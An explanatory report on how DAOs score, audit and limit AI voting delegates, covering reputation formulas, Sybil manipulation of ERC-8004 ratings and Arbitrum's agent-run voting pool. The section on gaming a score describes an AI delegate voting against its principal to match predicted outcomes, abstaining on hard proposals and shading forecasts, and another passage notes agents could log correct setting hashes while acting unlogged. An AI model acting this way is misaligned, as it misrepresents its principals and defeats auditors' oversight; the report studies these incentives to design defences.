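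AgentScore gives a new rater a weight of 1. Someone who was right 18 times out of 20 has a weight of 1.39, while someone who was right twice out of two has only 1.16, because two correct judgements could be luck. The weight always stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the best rater's weight is at most three times the worst's. AgentScore multiplies this weight by the amount staked and by a discount for anyone who holds more than a quarter of one side's stake.

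The weak point is that support for an agent counts as "correct" if the agent's trust stays above 50%, and trust depends on what other people stake. A rater can therefore build a good record by predicting what others will stake, much as a delegate can by voting with the majority. One open question in the post is how to stop raters from backing only agents that everyone already trusts.

A DAO that wanted to copy this method would need a standard that doesn't depend on the raters. It could check their judgements against later events, such as whether a borrower repaid. A rater who had warned against lending to the trading firm in Ines's DAO would then have more influence on the scores after the default, even if nobody had agreed at the time. But defaults and missed deliveries take months to appear, so few raters would build up a record quickly.

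### Trust passed from agent to agent

PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, ranks a web page by the pages that link to it, with links from highly ranked pages counting for more. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents the same way, using delegations instead of links. A delegation here is one agent assigning a task to another, not a transfer of voting power.

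Every completed task gets a value of 1, a partly completed one 0.5, one that runs out of time −0.2, and a failed one −0.5. These values decay with a half-life of 90 days, and their sum is the weight of the connection between the two agents. The score of agent i is then

Score(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ Score(j) × w(j→i) / out(j)

The sum covers all agents j that assign tasks to i. N is the number of agents, w(j→i) is the connection's weight after normalisation, and out(j) is the number of agents to which j assigns tasks. The constant d is 0.85, so every agent receives a small score regardless of its connections. Because each score depends on other scores, a computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The method then rescales them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and withholds the score of any agent with fewer than ten records.

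Volume can outweigh reliability in this method. Suppose a client gives one agent 20 tasks, which all succeed, and another agent 100 tasks, of which 40 fail. The first connection has a weight of 20 and the second has a weight of 60 − 20 = 40, so the less reliable agent receives more of the client's trust. If every task either succeeds or fails, an agent gains weight from more work as long as more than a third of its tasks succeed.

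The rescaling also makes scores hard to interpret. A score of 0.87 does not mean that the agent succeeds 87% of the time, and the top agent always gets 1, however poor it is. The rules also have gaps. Hori does not explain how negative connections enter the formula, though PageRank normally needs weights of zero or more. An example response combines 0.92 for booking, over 156 records, and 0.78 for scheduling, over 23 records, into an overall score of 0.87. That matches neither an average weighted by records, which would be 0.90, nor a simple average, which would be 0.85.

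Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Hori's draft, from May 2026, is individual and informational, so the organisation has not endorsed it. It expires on 2 November. Ethereum's registry would also provide little data for the method. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers January to June 2026, about 95% of agents had no client feedback and only 35 had more than four clients.

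### A published score in use

Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* sets out how the company's explorer, a website for browsing ERC-8004 agents, scores them from 0 to 100. On chains without a Validation Registry, the formula is

Score = 0.5882F + 0.2353C + 0.1765R

F is the average of ratings between 0 and 100 that have an approved tag, such as "trust" or "uptime". C is the number of different clients divided by the number of ratings, times 100. R is the percentage of ratings that clients have not revoked. If there are validations, their average gets a weight of 0.15 and the other weights shrink.

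If good reports count as 100 and bad ones as 0, and each comes from a different client who never revokes it, the three example agents score 100, 94 and 94, so the agent with one report again ranks first. Quicknode labels scores based on fewer than five reports or validations as low confidence and advises users to ignore them. This helps people who see the label, but software that reads only the score would wrongly pick the agent with one report.

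Because the ratings are public, anyone can recompute a score and check whether Quicknode followed its own rules. The rules can still produce strange results. To discourage large numbers of fake positive ratings, the formula cuts an agent's average by three quarters if it has at least 20 nearly identical ratings. An agent with 19 perfect ratings from 19 clients scores 100, and a twentieth perfect rating lowers its score to 56. The approved tags also include response time, which favours slower agents if clients report it in milliseconds, because a 90-millisecond reply adds a rating of 90 and a 10-millisecond reply adds a rating of 10.

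The company's documentation page on the Reputation Registry describes a penalty for ratings from wallets with little history, but the published formula does not include one.

### Service ratings and representation

Suppose the operator of Ines's agent also sells summaries of proposals, and 90 of 100 buyers rate them as good. The agent's beta estimate is 0.89, but this measures how much buyers liked the summaries, and Ines isn't a buyer. The agent could write excellent summaries and still vote against her wishes every time.

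The same formulas could measure fidelity if each report were the result of a spot check. An auditor would post a 1 if the agent's vote matched the principal's answer and a 0 if not, with a tag such as "fidelity" and a link to the method. Nine matches out of ten would give an estimated fidelity of 0.83. But a public record of each check would reveal how the principal wanted to vote, which would make bribery and pressure easier. Publishing totals across many principals would be safer.

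Existing scores would not reflect what such reports found. "Fidelity" isn't on Quicknode's list, so if each report came from a different address, an agent with only these reports would score 41 whether it had matched its principals every time or never. If one auditor posted 20 of them, the agent would score 19, because the formula treats a single source as suspicious. That is reasonable for customer reviews but not for an independent auditor's reports, which by definition come from a single source.

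Averaging different kinds of ratings produces a meaningless number. The sample entries in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include 99.77% uptime, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560, which average about 407. Averaging only ratings with the same tag does not always solve this. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, with a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some clients apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Some entries are not client ratings. Assay Protocol, an escrow service for agents, posts its own score, on a scale up to 1,000, after each successful payment.

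Validation results could mix the three audit questions in the same way. A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum thread runs a validator that judges whether a proposed action is sound, and gives 78 as a sample score. Another validator might give 100 because it has proof that the declared model ran. The average, 89, would measure neither the soundness of the action nor the strength of the proof. The participant suggested standard tags for types of validation, so that people wouldn't mistake an opinion for proof of how an agent had run. For AI delegates, a registry would need at least three such types: process, fidelity and quality.

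### Sold identities and changed models

An ERC-8004 identity is a token, so its owner can sell it. The sale clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings stay with the agent's ID number. Someone who buys an identity with 90 good reports out of 100 starts with a score of 0.89 without having done any work.

Token transfers are public, so an auditor could count only the ratings given since the latest transfer. That rule would sometimes discard an honest history, because platforms also register agents and then transfer the tokens to their users. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses. The rule would also miss a buyer who took over the company or the private key without transferring the token.

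An operator can change an agent's model without selling the agent. Suppose an agent earned 90 good reports out of 100 with one model, and has earned 6 out of 10 since its operator switched to a cheaper one. The beta estimate is 0.87 from all the reports and 0.58 from the new model's reports alone. The second figure describes the agent that will cast the next vote, but it is based on only ten reports.

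Merlini Ferrão (2026) proposed in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that agents reveal such changes by logging a hash of their settings with every action. The hash would cover the model, its provider, the agent's declared data sources and its rules for dealing with other agents. If it differed from the hash at registration, a client would know that something had changed. But the proposed hash leaves out the prompt, so an operator could rewrite a delegate's voting instructions without changing the hash. The operator also writes the log, and Merlini Ferrão acknowledges that an agent could record correct hashes while taking other actions without logging them.

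A trust score can estimate how often an agent does well on similar tasks, even if its results vary. A commenter in *ERC-8004* doubted that ratings are useful even for an unchanged agent, because the same agent given the same task twice will usually produce different results. That objection is too strong, but the variation does make a high score weak support for any single vote, especially on a type of decision the agent has not faced before.

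### Products that claim to rate governance agents

Quicknode and AgentScore publish formulas but rate agents in general. Quack AI, which is aimed at DAOs, offers "AI Twins", personal agents that vote for their users, and a dashboard for assigning or withdrawing voting power. It combines five measures into a "Governance Index", according to its *Delegation & AI Scoring*. Four rate the proposal: its urgency, its impact, its compliance with rules and whether software can safely carry it out. The fifth rates the agent, whose influence rises or falls with its "past accuracy".

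The description gives no formula, no weights, no results for any agent and no definition of accuracy. If accuracy means voting for the winning side, an agent could score well by always voting yes. If it means fidelity or good consequences, Quack AI would need evidence that its description doesn't mention.

Quack AI also says that its system is transparent and minimises the risk of manipulation, but nobody outside the company can test either claim without a formula or data. The proposal scores might still help a reader decide which proposals to look at first. As a rating of agents, the index is harder to check than the activity scores of Karma or Arbitrum, which at least have published formulas.

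### Registry scores and voting power

No DAO appears to assign voting power based on ERC-8004 scores. Blockful's agents and Cybergov relied on delegated tokens for their voting power, and Arbitrum's activity scores affected delegates' pay but not their number of votes.

The closest development among Ethereum's standards is ERC-8436, a draft framework for group decisions involving people, AI agents or contracts. It includes voting procedures, appeals, and registries for policies, ballots and results. The draft entered the standards repository on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), but it has not been adopted as a standard.

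Some developers oppose linking scores to power at all. In the forum thread, the participant maceip wrote that "reputation should not become permission", and argued that a user authorises particular code to perform a limited action, not an agent's name. A DAO that did link them would have to decide how to treat new agents. If it multiplied each agent's delegated tokens by its beta estimate, an agent with no reports would vote with half of its delegated tokens, and one good report would raise that share to two thirds.

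## Fake identities, false feedback and unreliable scores

The operator of an AI agent can use extra accounts to write reports that praise its own agent or attack a rival's. On the Base blockchain, each report costs about a quarter of a cent. Security researchers use the term "Sybil identities" for accounts that one party controls and presents as separate participants.

In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues published the first study of ERC-8004 registrations and ratings across several blockchains. The table gives the results for each blockchain.

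### Agents and reviewers on three blockchains

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
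| Rated agents left with no ratings without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The figures for services are upper limits on the share of agents that work, because Xiong and colleagues checked that an agent's description file had the right format and listed a service, but not that the service did what it promised. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a description file. A single description of a trading agent covered 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

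A few reviewers can dominate the ratings even if none of them is fake. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), one address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings given to the first 10,000 agents. That address might belong to an honest service that checks whether agents are online, since "liveness" is one of the common tags. But an average of all 980 ratings would still mostly reflect one rater's method.

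### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

An address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it before it can submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same address, including across blockchains. They ignored funders that were contracts, because many unrelated people can receive money through the same contract.

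They report no error rate for this method, which can group unrelated people together and miss accounts run by the same person. Crypto exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses, so two strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange could end up in one group. The description of the method mentions no step that removes exchanges. An attacker could avoid detection by funding each account from a different source.

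An attacker could also fund the accounts through a contract. On Base, one operator did this with 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. The funding test excludes contracts, so it would probably have missed this group. Xiong and colleagues found it by tracing the funding transactions to their sender and comparing the accounts' behaviour.

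The reviewers' behaviour also supports the method's results for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 arrived within 24 hours. Independent customers would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The evidence is much weaker for two reviewers who share a funder and have written one rating each, so the percentages in the table are rough estimates.

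Reviewers flagged as coordinated may not be trying to promote an agent. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Repeatedly giving a score of 70 would be an unusual way to promote an agent, and some of these accounts may belong to automated testing services. Even so, more than three-quarters of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and on Base have no ratings from unflagged reviewers.

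Agents' scores are also inconsistent across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two were essentially uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some agents may offer different services on each blockchain, but if the scores measured general reliability, they should agree more closely.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

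Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and concluded that the average of all ratings in the registry meets none of them.

| Condition | Finding | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Scores, yes-or-no answers and revenue share one field | A list that fixes each tag's unit, range and direction |
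| A few false ratings cannot move the score far | One extreme rating can set the average to almost any value | A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence |
| Each rating reflects a real interaction | At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain cite no payment or task | Proof of an interaction, or separate counts of ratings with and without it |
| Manipulation costs more than it can gain | One rating usually suffices and costs a few cents at most | Stakes or payment-based weights that make influence more expensive |

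They also recommend a standard test for telling live agents from placeholders, and a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity and caps each group's influence. They have not built or tested these changes.

The second condition fails because the contract accepts enormous positive and negative numbers. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

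moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this attack, but the attacker could submit more ratings instead. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The beta estimate offers little more protection. An agent with 30 good reports out of 100 has an estimate of 0.30 and needs 608 fake good reports to reach 0.90. Submitting them on Base would cost about $1.64, plus the cost of setting up the accounts.

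A median is harder to move because the attacker has to supply about half of the ratings. But flagged reviewers already supply more than 90% of them on two of the three blockchains. Penalties for suspicious ratings can also backfire. Quicknode's formula marks an agent down for near-identical ratings, so a rival could trigger the penalty by submitting the twentieth perfect rating.

Ratings that cite a payment are currently no more trustworthy than those that don't, because the registry doesn't check the citation. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment, the same share as for ratings that cited nothing. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for actual payments, and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents there commonly accept. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way.

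To judge whether manipulation is profitable, the researchers compared its cost with the payments agents had received. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain. It would greatly underestimate an attacker's gain from manipulating an AI delegate's ratings, because the delegate could have no income and still cast the deciding vote on a $2 million loan.

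### Why cheap identities defeat a global average

Token voting has some built-in protection against Sybil identities. A holder who splits 10,000 tokens among a hundred addresses still has 10,000 votes. A rating system that counts each address equally lacks this protection, because the same holder could submit a hundred ratings instead of one.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) showed how hard it is to count participants without a central authority that checks who they are. A system can try to tell two participants apart by giving them a task that one could not complete alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles at once. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest participant the system must accept can pass as a hundred participants. If the system tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many as it likes.

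Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake identities either. If a DAO accepts any rater with three sponsors, three colluding raters can admit a thousand fake ones. Douceur also proved that honest members must all test newcomers at the same time, because otherwise one attacker can present a different identity to each group of sponsors. He concluded that no large open system could realistically meet all the necessary conditions.

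Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that, as Jonathan Traupman explains, relabelling the accounts would not change it.

An attacker can exploit a symmetric scoring formula by copying the pattern of ratings. Suppose the attacker creates a fake account for every real one and reproduces all the ratings among the fakes. The copy of the best-rated agent then occupies the same position as the original, so the formula must give both the same score. The attacker's new agent ties for first place without having done anything.

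The PageRank formula in Hori's draft has this weakness because it gives every agent the same small base score. If 100 fake clients assign tasks only to one agent, each passes on 85% of its base score. The agent's score before rescaling is then at least

1 + 0.85 × 100 = 86

times the base.

A score can avoid this by starting from someone the user already trusts. In a maximum-flow score, each link between two agents has a capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the user through these links. A fake account linked to the user only through an attacker can't receive more trust than the attacker does. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that the fake accounts' scores can still add up to more. If 10 units of trust can reach the attacker, each of 100 fake accounts can have a score of 10. Users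 who give $10 of business to every agent with that score would risk $1,000 on the fake accounts.

### Limiting losses with a trust network

AgentValve (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) prevents this by using up trust as payments pass through the network. Each link has a capacity in dollars or another currency, and a client can pay an agent only if the links between them have enough capacity left. The system reserves that capacity when the payment goes through. It restores the capacity if the client is satisfied or gives no verdict in time, but removes it permanently if the client complains.

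In Zhang and colleagues' example, an attacker controls one agent that honest agents trust and four fake agents behind it. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents to the attacker's agents. The attacker sets the capacities among its own agents to 1,000.

Suppose one client pays 10 to the first fake agent through one link, and another client pays 6 to the second fake agent through the other. Only 4 units now remain. If a third client tries to pay 5 to the third fake agent, the system refuses, however many fake agents vouch for it. In general, if H is the honest side and A the attacker's side,

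Greatest loss at one time ≤ sum of the capacities of all links from H to A

The limit here is 20, whether the attacker has four fake agents or 10,000. It held in a test with 10,000 fakes. Under two policies based on global scores, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

The limit applies only to payments at risk at any one moment, so losses can add up. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the attacker can take another 20. Satisfied clients also create new trust equal to what they paid, so an attacker can raise the limit by delivering good work for a while.

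This protection also burdens honest agents. A new seller can get its first incoming trust from one of a few designated honest parties, but it must pay a non-refundable fee equal to that trust. Someone still has to choose those parties, which fits Douceur's result. On a network that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, the system refused half of 100 test payments, even with generous limits on the length and number of paths. In 44 cases, no combination of paths carried enough trust for the payment. Refusals almost disappeared on simulated networks where every agent had six outgoing links, but real users would first have to build that many relationships.

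Malicious buyers can also damage the network by paying honest sellers and then complaining about them. With paths of up to ten links, each dollar they pay destroys at most nine dollars of trust between honest agents. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21.

### Applying the limit to votes

For votes, the trust links would have to carry voting power instead of money. A token holder could let a trusted friend pass on up to 10,000 of the holder's votes to agents the friend trusts. The system would reserve the votes until the poll closed, so nobody could count the same trust twice on one proposal. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system that used trust links to limit the influence of fake votes.

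With two links of 10,000 votes each, an attacker's agents could cast at most 20,000 delegated votes, however many agents there were. But limiting votes does not limit the money at risk. Without Ines's tokens, the loan in her DAO passed by 980,000 votes to 970,000, so another 20,000 votes against would have defeated it. The same 20,000 votes might make no difference in another DAO, so each DAO would have to set the limit according to how close its votes usually are, and perhaps lower it for large payments.

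A buyer who trusts a dishonest seller loses their own money, while an agent that approves a bad loan costs every token holder money, including those who never trusted it. The limit would also not affect tokens that the attacker owns.

Feedback is the hardest part to adapt. A buyer can often tell within a day whether a service arrived, but Ines may learn of an unfaithful vote only if someone asks her about it, and the borrower may take a year to default. If the trust were restored when a principal gave no feedback, most bad votes would have no consequences, but if it stayed reserved, inattentive principals would gradually leave the whole network with no trust available for new votes. A practical compromise would be to restore the trust after each vote but reduce it whenever a random spot check finds a mismatch.

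### What each defence costs honest users

| Defence | What an attacker needs | Cost to honest users | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of interaction | A payment or delegation for every rating | Fees, and a public record of whom they dealt with | An operator can pay its own agent |
| Stakes | Money to lock up for every rating | Locked money, and the risk of losing a dispute unfairly | Somebody has to judge disputes |
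| Identity checks | A verified person for every rater | Privacy, and exclusion of people who cannot pass | Verified people can sell their ratings |
| Chosen raters | The cooperation of a rater the user trusts | Work to choose them, and few openings for new raters | Power rests with a few people |

Proof of payment stops strangers from rating an agent for free, but it is much less effective against the agent's own operator. If the operator's fake client pays the operator's agent $5, the operator gets the money back and loses only the fees.

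For AI delegates, a record of delegation would be better evidence than a payment. A DAO could accept ratings only from addresses that had delegated to the agent, and weight each rating by the number of tokens delegated. Nobody would then gain influence by splitting tokens among many addresses, and honest principals would give up little extra privacy because on-chain delegations are already public. But an operator that supplied half of its agent's delegated tokens would control half of the rating.

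Stakes deter attackers only if false ratings often lead to a loss. Suppose every rating requires a $10 stake for 30 days. The attacker with 608 fake reports has to lock up $6,080, but if nobody disputes the reports, the attacker gets the money back and loses only about $25 in interest at 5% a year. An honest rater with little money may be unable to post the stake.

Identity checks come closest to the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. They also link a person to a wallet, which can reveal the person's holdings and votes to whoever stores the data. Traupman mentions a cheaper approach, which is to require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be hard for software, when someone opens an account. ERC-8004 can't rely on this, because many of its legitimate clients are software.

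ERC-8004 already lets users defend against fake feedback by choosing their raters, since its averaging function counts only the clients a user lists. Any number of fake accounts will leave the average unchanged if none of them is on the list. The main drawback is that someone has to make the list and keep checking the raters on it.

Speculators and long-term holders in a DAO could also rely on different raters instead of sharing one list. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want incompatible things.

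For AI delegates, chosen auditors seem to offer the most protection with the least burden on honest users. The DAO can see who delegated to an agent, so an auditor can check a random sample of those delegators, and ratings from strangers add little.

### Gaming a score without fake accounts

An agent can also earn a misleading score through its own votes. Suppose Ines's agent is sure that she would vote no on a proposal, but thinks the proposal has an 80% chance of passing. If its score is the share of its votes that match the outcome, it can expect 0.8 points for voting yes and 0.2 for voting no, so it can expect a higher score if it votes against her wishes.

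This can happen without the operator intending it. An operator that tests twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate will tend to pick a prompt that makes the agent follow the majority. Comparing the agent's votes with Ines's own answers, collected after the poll closes, removes the reward for predicting the winner.

An agent can still raise its score by avoiding difficult votes if the score leaves out abstentions. Suppose an agent faces 80 easy proposals and 20 hard ones, and its principal wants a yes or no vote on all of them. The agent votes as its principal would 95% of the time on the easy proposals and 60% of the time on the hard ones.

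| | Votes on everything | Abstains on hard proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 88 | 76 |
| Mismatches | 12 | 4 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 20 |
| Matches as a share of votes cast | 88% | 95% |
| Score with equal penalty | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Abstaining raises the usual percentage by seven points, although the principal loses 12 votes that would have been right and avoids only eight that would have been wrong. The last row uses a rule that removes this incentive:

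Score = (matches − c × mismatches) / all proposals

Here c is the penalty for a mismatch, and an abstention earns nothing. If the agent has a probability p of matching its principal, voting beats abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the agent should vote whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the principal considers a wrong vote three times as bad as a right one is good, they can set c to 3, and the agent should then abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. The mandate should fix c in advance, since an operator who chose it afterwards could pick the value that gave the agent the best score. If the principal would have abstained, an abstention should count as a match.

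Forecasts need a similar rule. If an agent believes that an event has probability p but publishes q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for publishing anything other than the agent's true estimate. Suppose the agent thinks a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting while everyone else says 2%. Its expected score is 0.21 if it publishes 30% and a worse 0.288 if it copies the others. The DAO can score every missing forecast as 0.25 to stop the agent from skipping hard questions. An honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25.

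## How organisations have used audits to grant, limit or end an agent's voting power

Arbitrum appears to be the only DAO whose members have voted to cut an AI delegate's voting power. When they did so in June 2025, they knew a good deal about the delegate's mandate and turnout but very little about how well its agents voted.

### A pool meant for people

Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) requested the voting power of seven million ARB from Arbitrum's treasury for one year. People could claim a free, non-transferable Voter Pass and use it to vote on what the pool should do. They also had to pass a check by Gitcoin Passport, a service that looks for signs that an account belongs to a real, distinct person. The pool then cast all its votes for the option most of its voters had chosen.

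Event Horizon reasoned that someone with $500 of ARB had no reason to vote alone, but that in a pool with few voters they would help steer a large block, and that this influence would attract newcomers. A critic on the forum later reminded Event Horizon that it had estimated more than 2,600 voters with a "meaningful say".

The DAO approved the plan in September 2024 with several controls. Three members of a five-person oversight committee could turn the pool's vote into an abstention. The DAO could recall the tokens through a Snapshot vote, without waiting for an on-chain vote. Event Horizon received 200,000 ARB, worth about $100,000 at the time, and set aside a fifth of it for twice-yearly reports on turnout and other measures.

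### From people to agents

Few people took part. Event Horizon later put the average at 10 to 15 voters per proposal over the first six months. The critic counted 16 and pointed out that many of them were already Arbitrum delegates, so the pool had brought in even fewer new participants.

About five months into the programme, Event Horizon moved all voting to AI agents. After a user answered a few questions, an agent voted in the pool on every proposal until the user told it otherwise. The later figures in the table include the pool's votes on a quorum rule, in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP* (2025), and on a council election, in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025).

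| Period | Votes per proposal | Cast by |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2024 | More than 2,600 | People |
| October 2024 | 15 | People |
| December 2024 | 18 | People |
| Early 2025 | 80–90, then 150 | Agents |
| June 2025 | 218 | Agents |
| October 2025 | 378 | Agents |
| December 2025 | 385 | Agents |

The highest figure is only 15% of the forecast. But turnout rose roughly tenfold within weeks, and Event Horizon presented this as proof that people had stayed away because voting took effort.

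Turnout rose as the figure changed from counting people who voted on each proposal in 2024 to counting active agents from 2025. Someone who set up an agent in March and never returned still added one to the turnout in December. The count falls only if users or Event Horizon switch agents off.

Event Horizon also reported that the number of voters with more than 1,000 ARB behind them had risen from about 280 to about 430. It got this figure by dividing the pool's tokens among its agents, at roughly 43,000 ARB each. But the pool voted as a block, so the share of any agent in the minority went to the option its user opposed, even if the agent represented that user perfectly.

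*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* overstates the role of Event Horizon's agents. It describes more than 200 agents that processed over $204 million in votes, but Event Horizon had already reported the $204 million in October 2024, before it had any agents. The figure was also cumulative, so the same tokens were counted again on every proposal.

### What members could and could not check

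Anyone could look up the pool's totals on Snapshot, though they were in a separate sub-space and at least one user had failed to find them. The agents' reasons were harder to get, because users could read only their own agent's rationales. Event Horizon passed a combined version to delegates by hand. In the forum thread on the pool's future, a delegate complained of not clearly understanding how the agents decided or where to see their voting record. The user who had failed to override an agent could not tell from the public record whether others had the same problem.

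In early 2025, someone, probably from Arbitrum's delegate circles, used fake (Sybil) accounts to influence a pool vote with about 30 voters, which raised doubts about who the voters were. Event Horizon called the incident trolling and blamed its Gitcoin requirement, which it had set too low.

The pool was easy to manipulate because it counted accounts instead of tokens. If 15 honest voters split eight to seven, two fake accounts could reverse the result and direct all seven million votes, worth about $3.5 million at the 2024 price.

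Event Horizon responded by blocking VPNs, tracking internet addresses and searching users' conversations with their agents for similarities. It could also freeze suspicious groups of agents, and promised to report each freeze to the DAO. These measures probably made casual attacks harder, but they also gave the operator a way to change voting results. An auditor would need to know which agents were frozen, the evidence against each, and how the pool would have voted with them included.

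Event Horizon argued that growth would protect the pool, since an attacker would have to outnumber a growing number of honest agents. This is true, but the advertised set-up time was under two minutes, so an attacker who got past the checks could create 151 agents to outvote 150 in about five hours. Event Horizon admitted that it could not be certain each agent belonged to a different person. SEEDGov asked in L2BEAT's forum thread who controlled the 187 agents then active, when only 18 people had voted in December.

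### The dispute over the mandate

Event Horizon defended itself by saying that its mission had always been to increase the number of voters. It argued that telling an agent to vote yes is no different from pressing a yes button. After calls with several dozen users, the team had concluded that people vote only if they think it is worth the effort. In its view, free voting power had made voting more worthwhile, and agents would now reduce the effort.

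The comparison with a button is fair when a user tells the agent how to vote on a particular proposal, but much weaker when the user answers a few questions and leaves the agent to decide. Event Horizon had the chat logs and could have counted these two kinds of vote separately, but it published only the total.

The critic instead concluded from the low turnout that people weren't interested, since they had been offered influence over seven million votes and had stayed away. In his view, an agent acting for an uninterested person did not give that person a meaningful say. He did not rule out that such agents might be useful, but he wanted the DAO to approve the change in a new vote.

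Turnout could have jumped because agents removed a real obstacle or because uninterested users set up an agent once and forgot it, so the jump doesn't settle who was right about people's motives. The critic's point about approval doesn't depend on those motives. The 2024 proposal described voting by pass holders and never mentioned AI agents.

### The vote in June 2025

L2BEAT, a research group that had voted for the original delegation, brought the matter to a vote. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered three options:

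- A: acknowledge the move to AI agents but keep the delegation at seven million ARB.
- B: acknowledge the move and reduce the delegation to 100,000 ARB.
- C: end the delegation and return all the tokens.

GFX Labs (2025), a delegate that recommended option B, also lists a choice to abstain. Several participants wanted an amount between options A and B, such as 500,000 or one million ARB.

Event Horizon supported the proposal and left the amount to the delegates. Its own pool cast 189 votes for option B, 25 for option A and three for option C, with one abstention.

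The main argument for keeping the tokens in the pool concerned quorum and had little to do with how the agents voted. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum for constitutional proposals and planned to lower it from 5% to 4.5%. One delegate, JoJo, estimated that removing seven million active votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. Brook, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, replied that past turnout suggested the pool did not usually decide whether a proposal reached quorum. A DAO that values a delegate mainly for its participation has little reason to assess how well it votes.

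Option B received the most votes, and more than 3% of the votable supply took part, according to an update in the same thread. The MSS, a group of signers that held the delegated tokens, then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. The update does not include vote counts for each option, so it is unclear whether B won a majority or only a plurality.

Most delegates who explained their votes cited the unapproved change of mandate. Some also mentioned low turnout or doubts about who controlled the agents. Almost nobody pointed to a vote the agents had got wrong, and one delegate wrote that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year. The DAO therefore cut the delegation without checking how the agents had produced their votes, whether the votes matched their users' wishes, or whether they had been good for Arbitrum. The project's change of purpose was enough reason to withdraw its power,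 but the DAO would need those answers to decide whether to restore it.

Offering two options for change, B and C, could have split the vote against A. If 45% had chosen A, 30% B and 25% C, the pool would have kept all its tokens even though 55% wanted it to have fewer. Entropy later proposed a procedure for cancelling Arbitrum projects, in which the option with the most votes wins as long as the options for change together reach a 3% quorum. A would still win under that procedure with the same votes. A ranked ballot would avoid the problem by moving votes from the weaker option for change to the stronger one.

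### After the vote

*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the delegation expired around September 2025 and that the community declined to renew it. The paper treats this as evidence that fixed terms work. But the June vote had already removed 98.6% of the tokens, so the right to recall them early mattered far more than the end date.

The pool continued to hold internal votes. In November 2025 it voted 339 to 25, with two abstentions, to reconfirm a council member of AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment programme, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Tim Chang reconfirmation for AGV council*. These figures don't show how many ARB tokens, if any, the pool still controlled.

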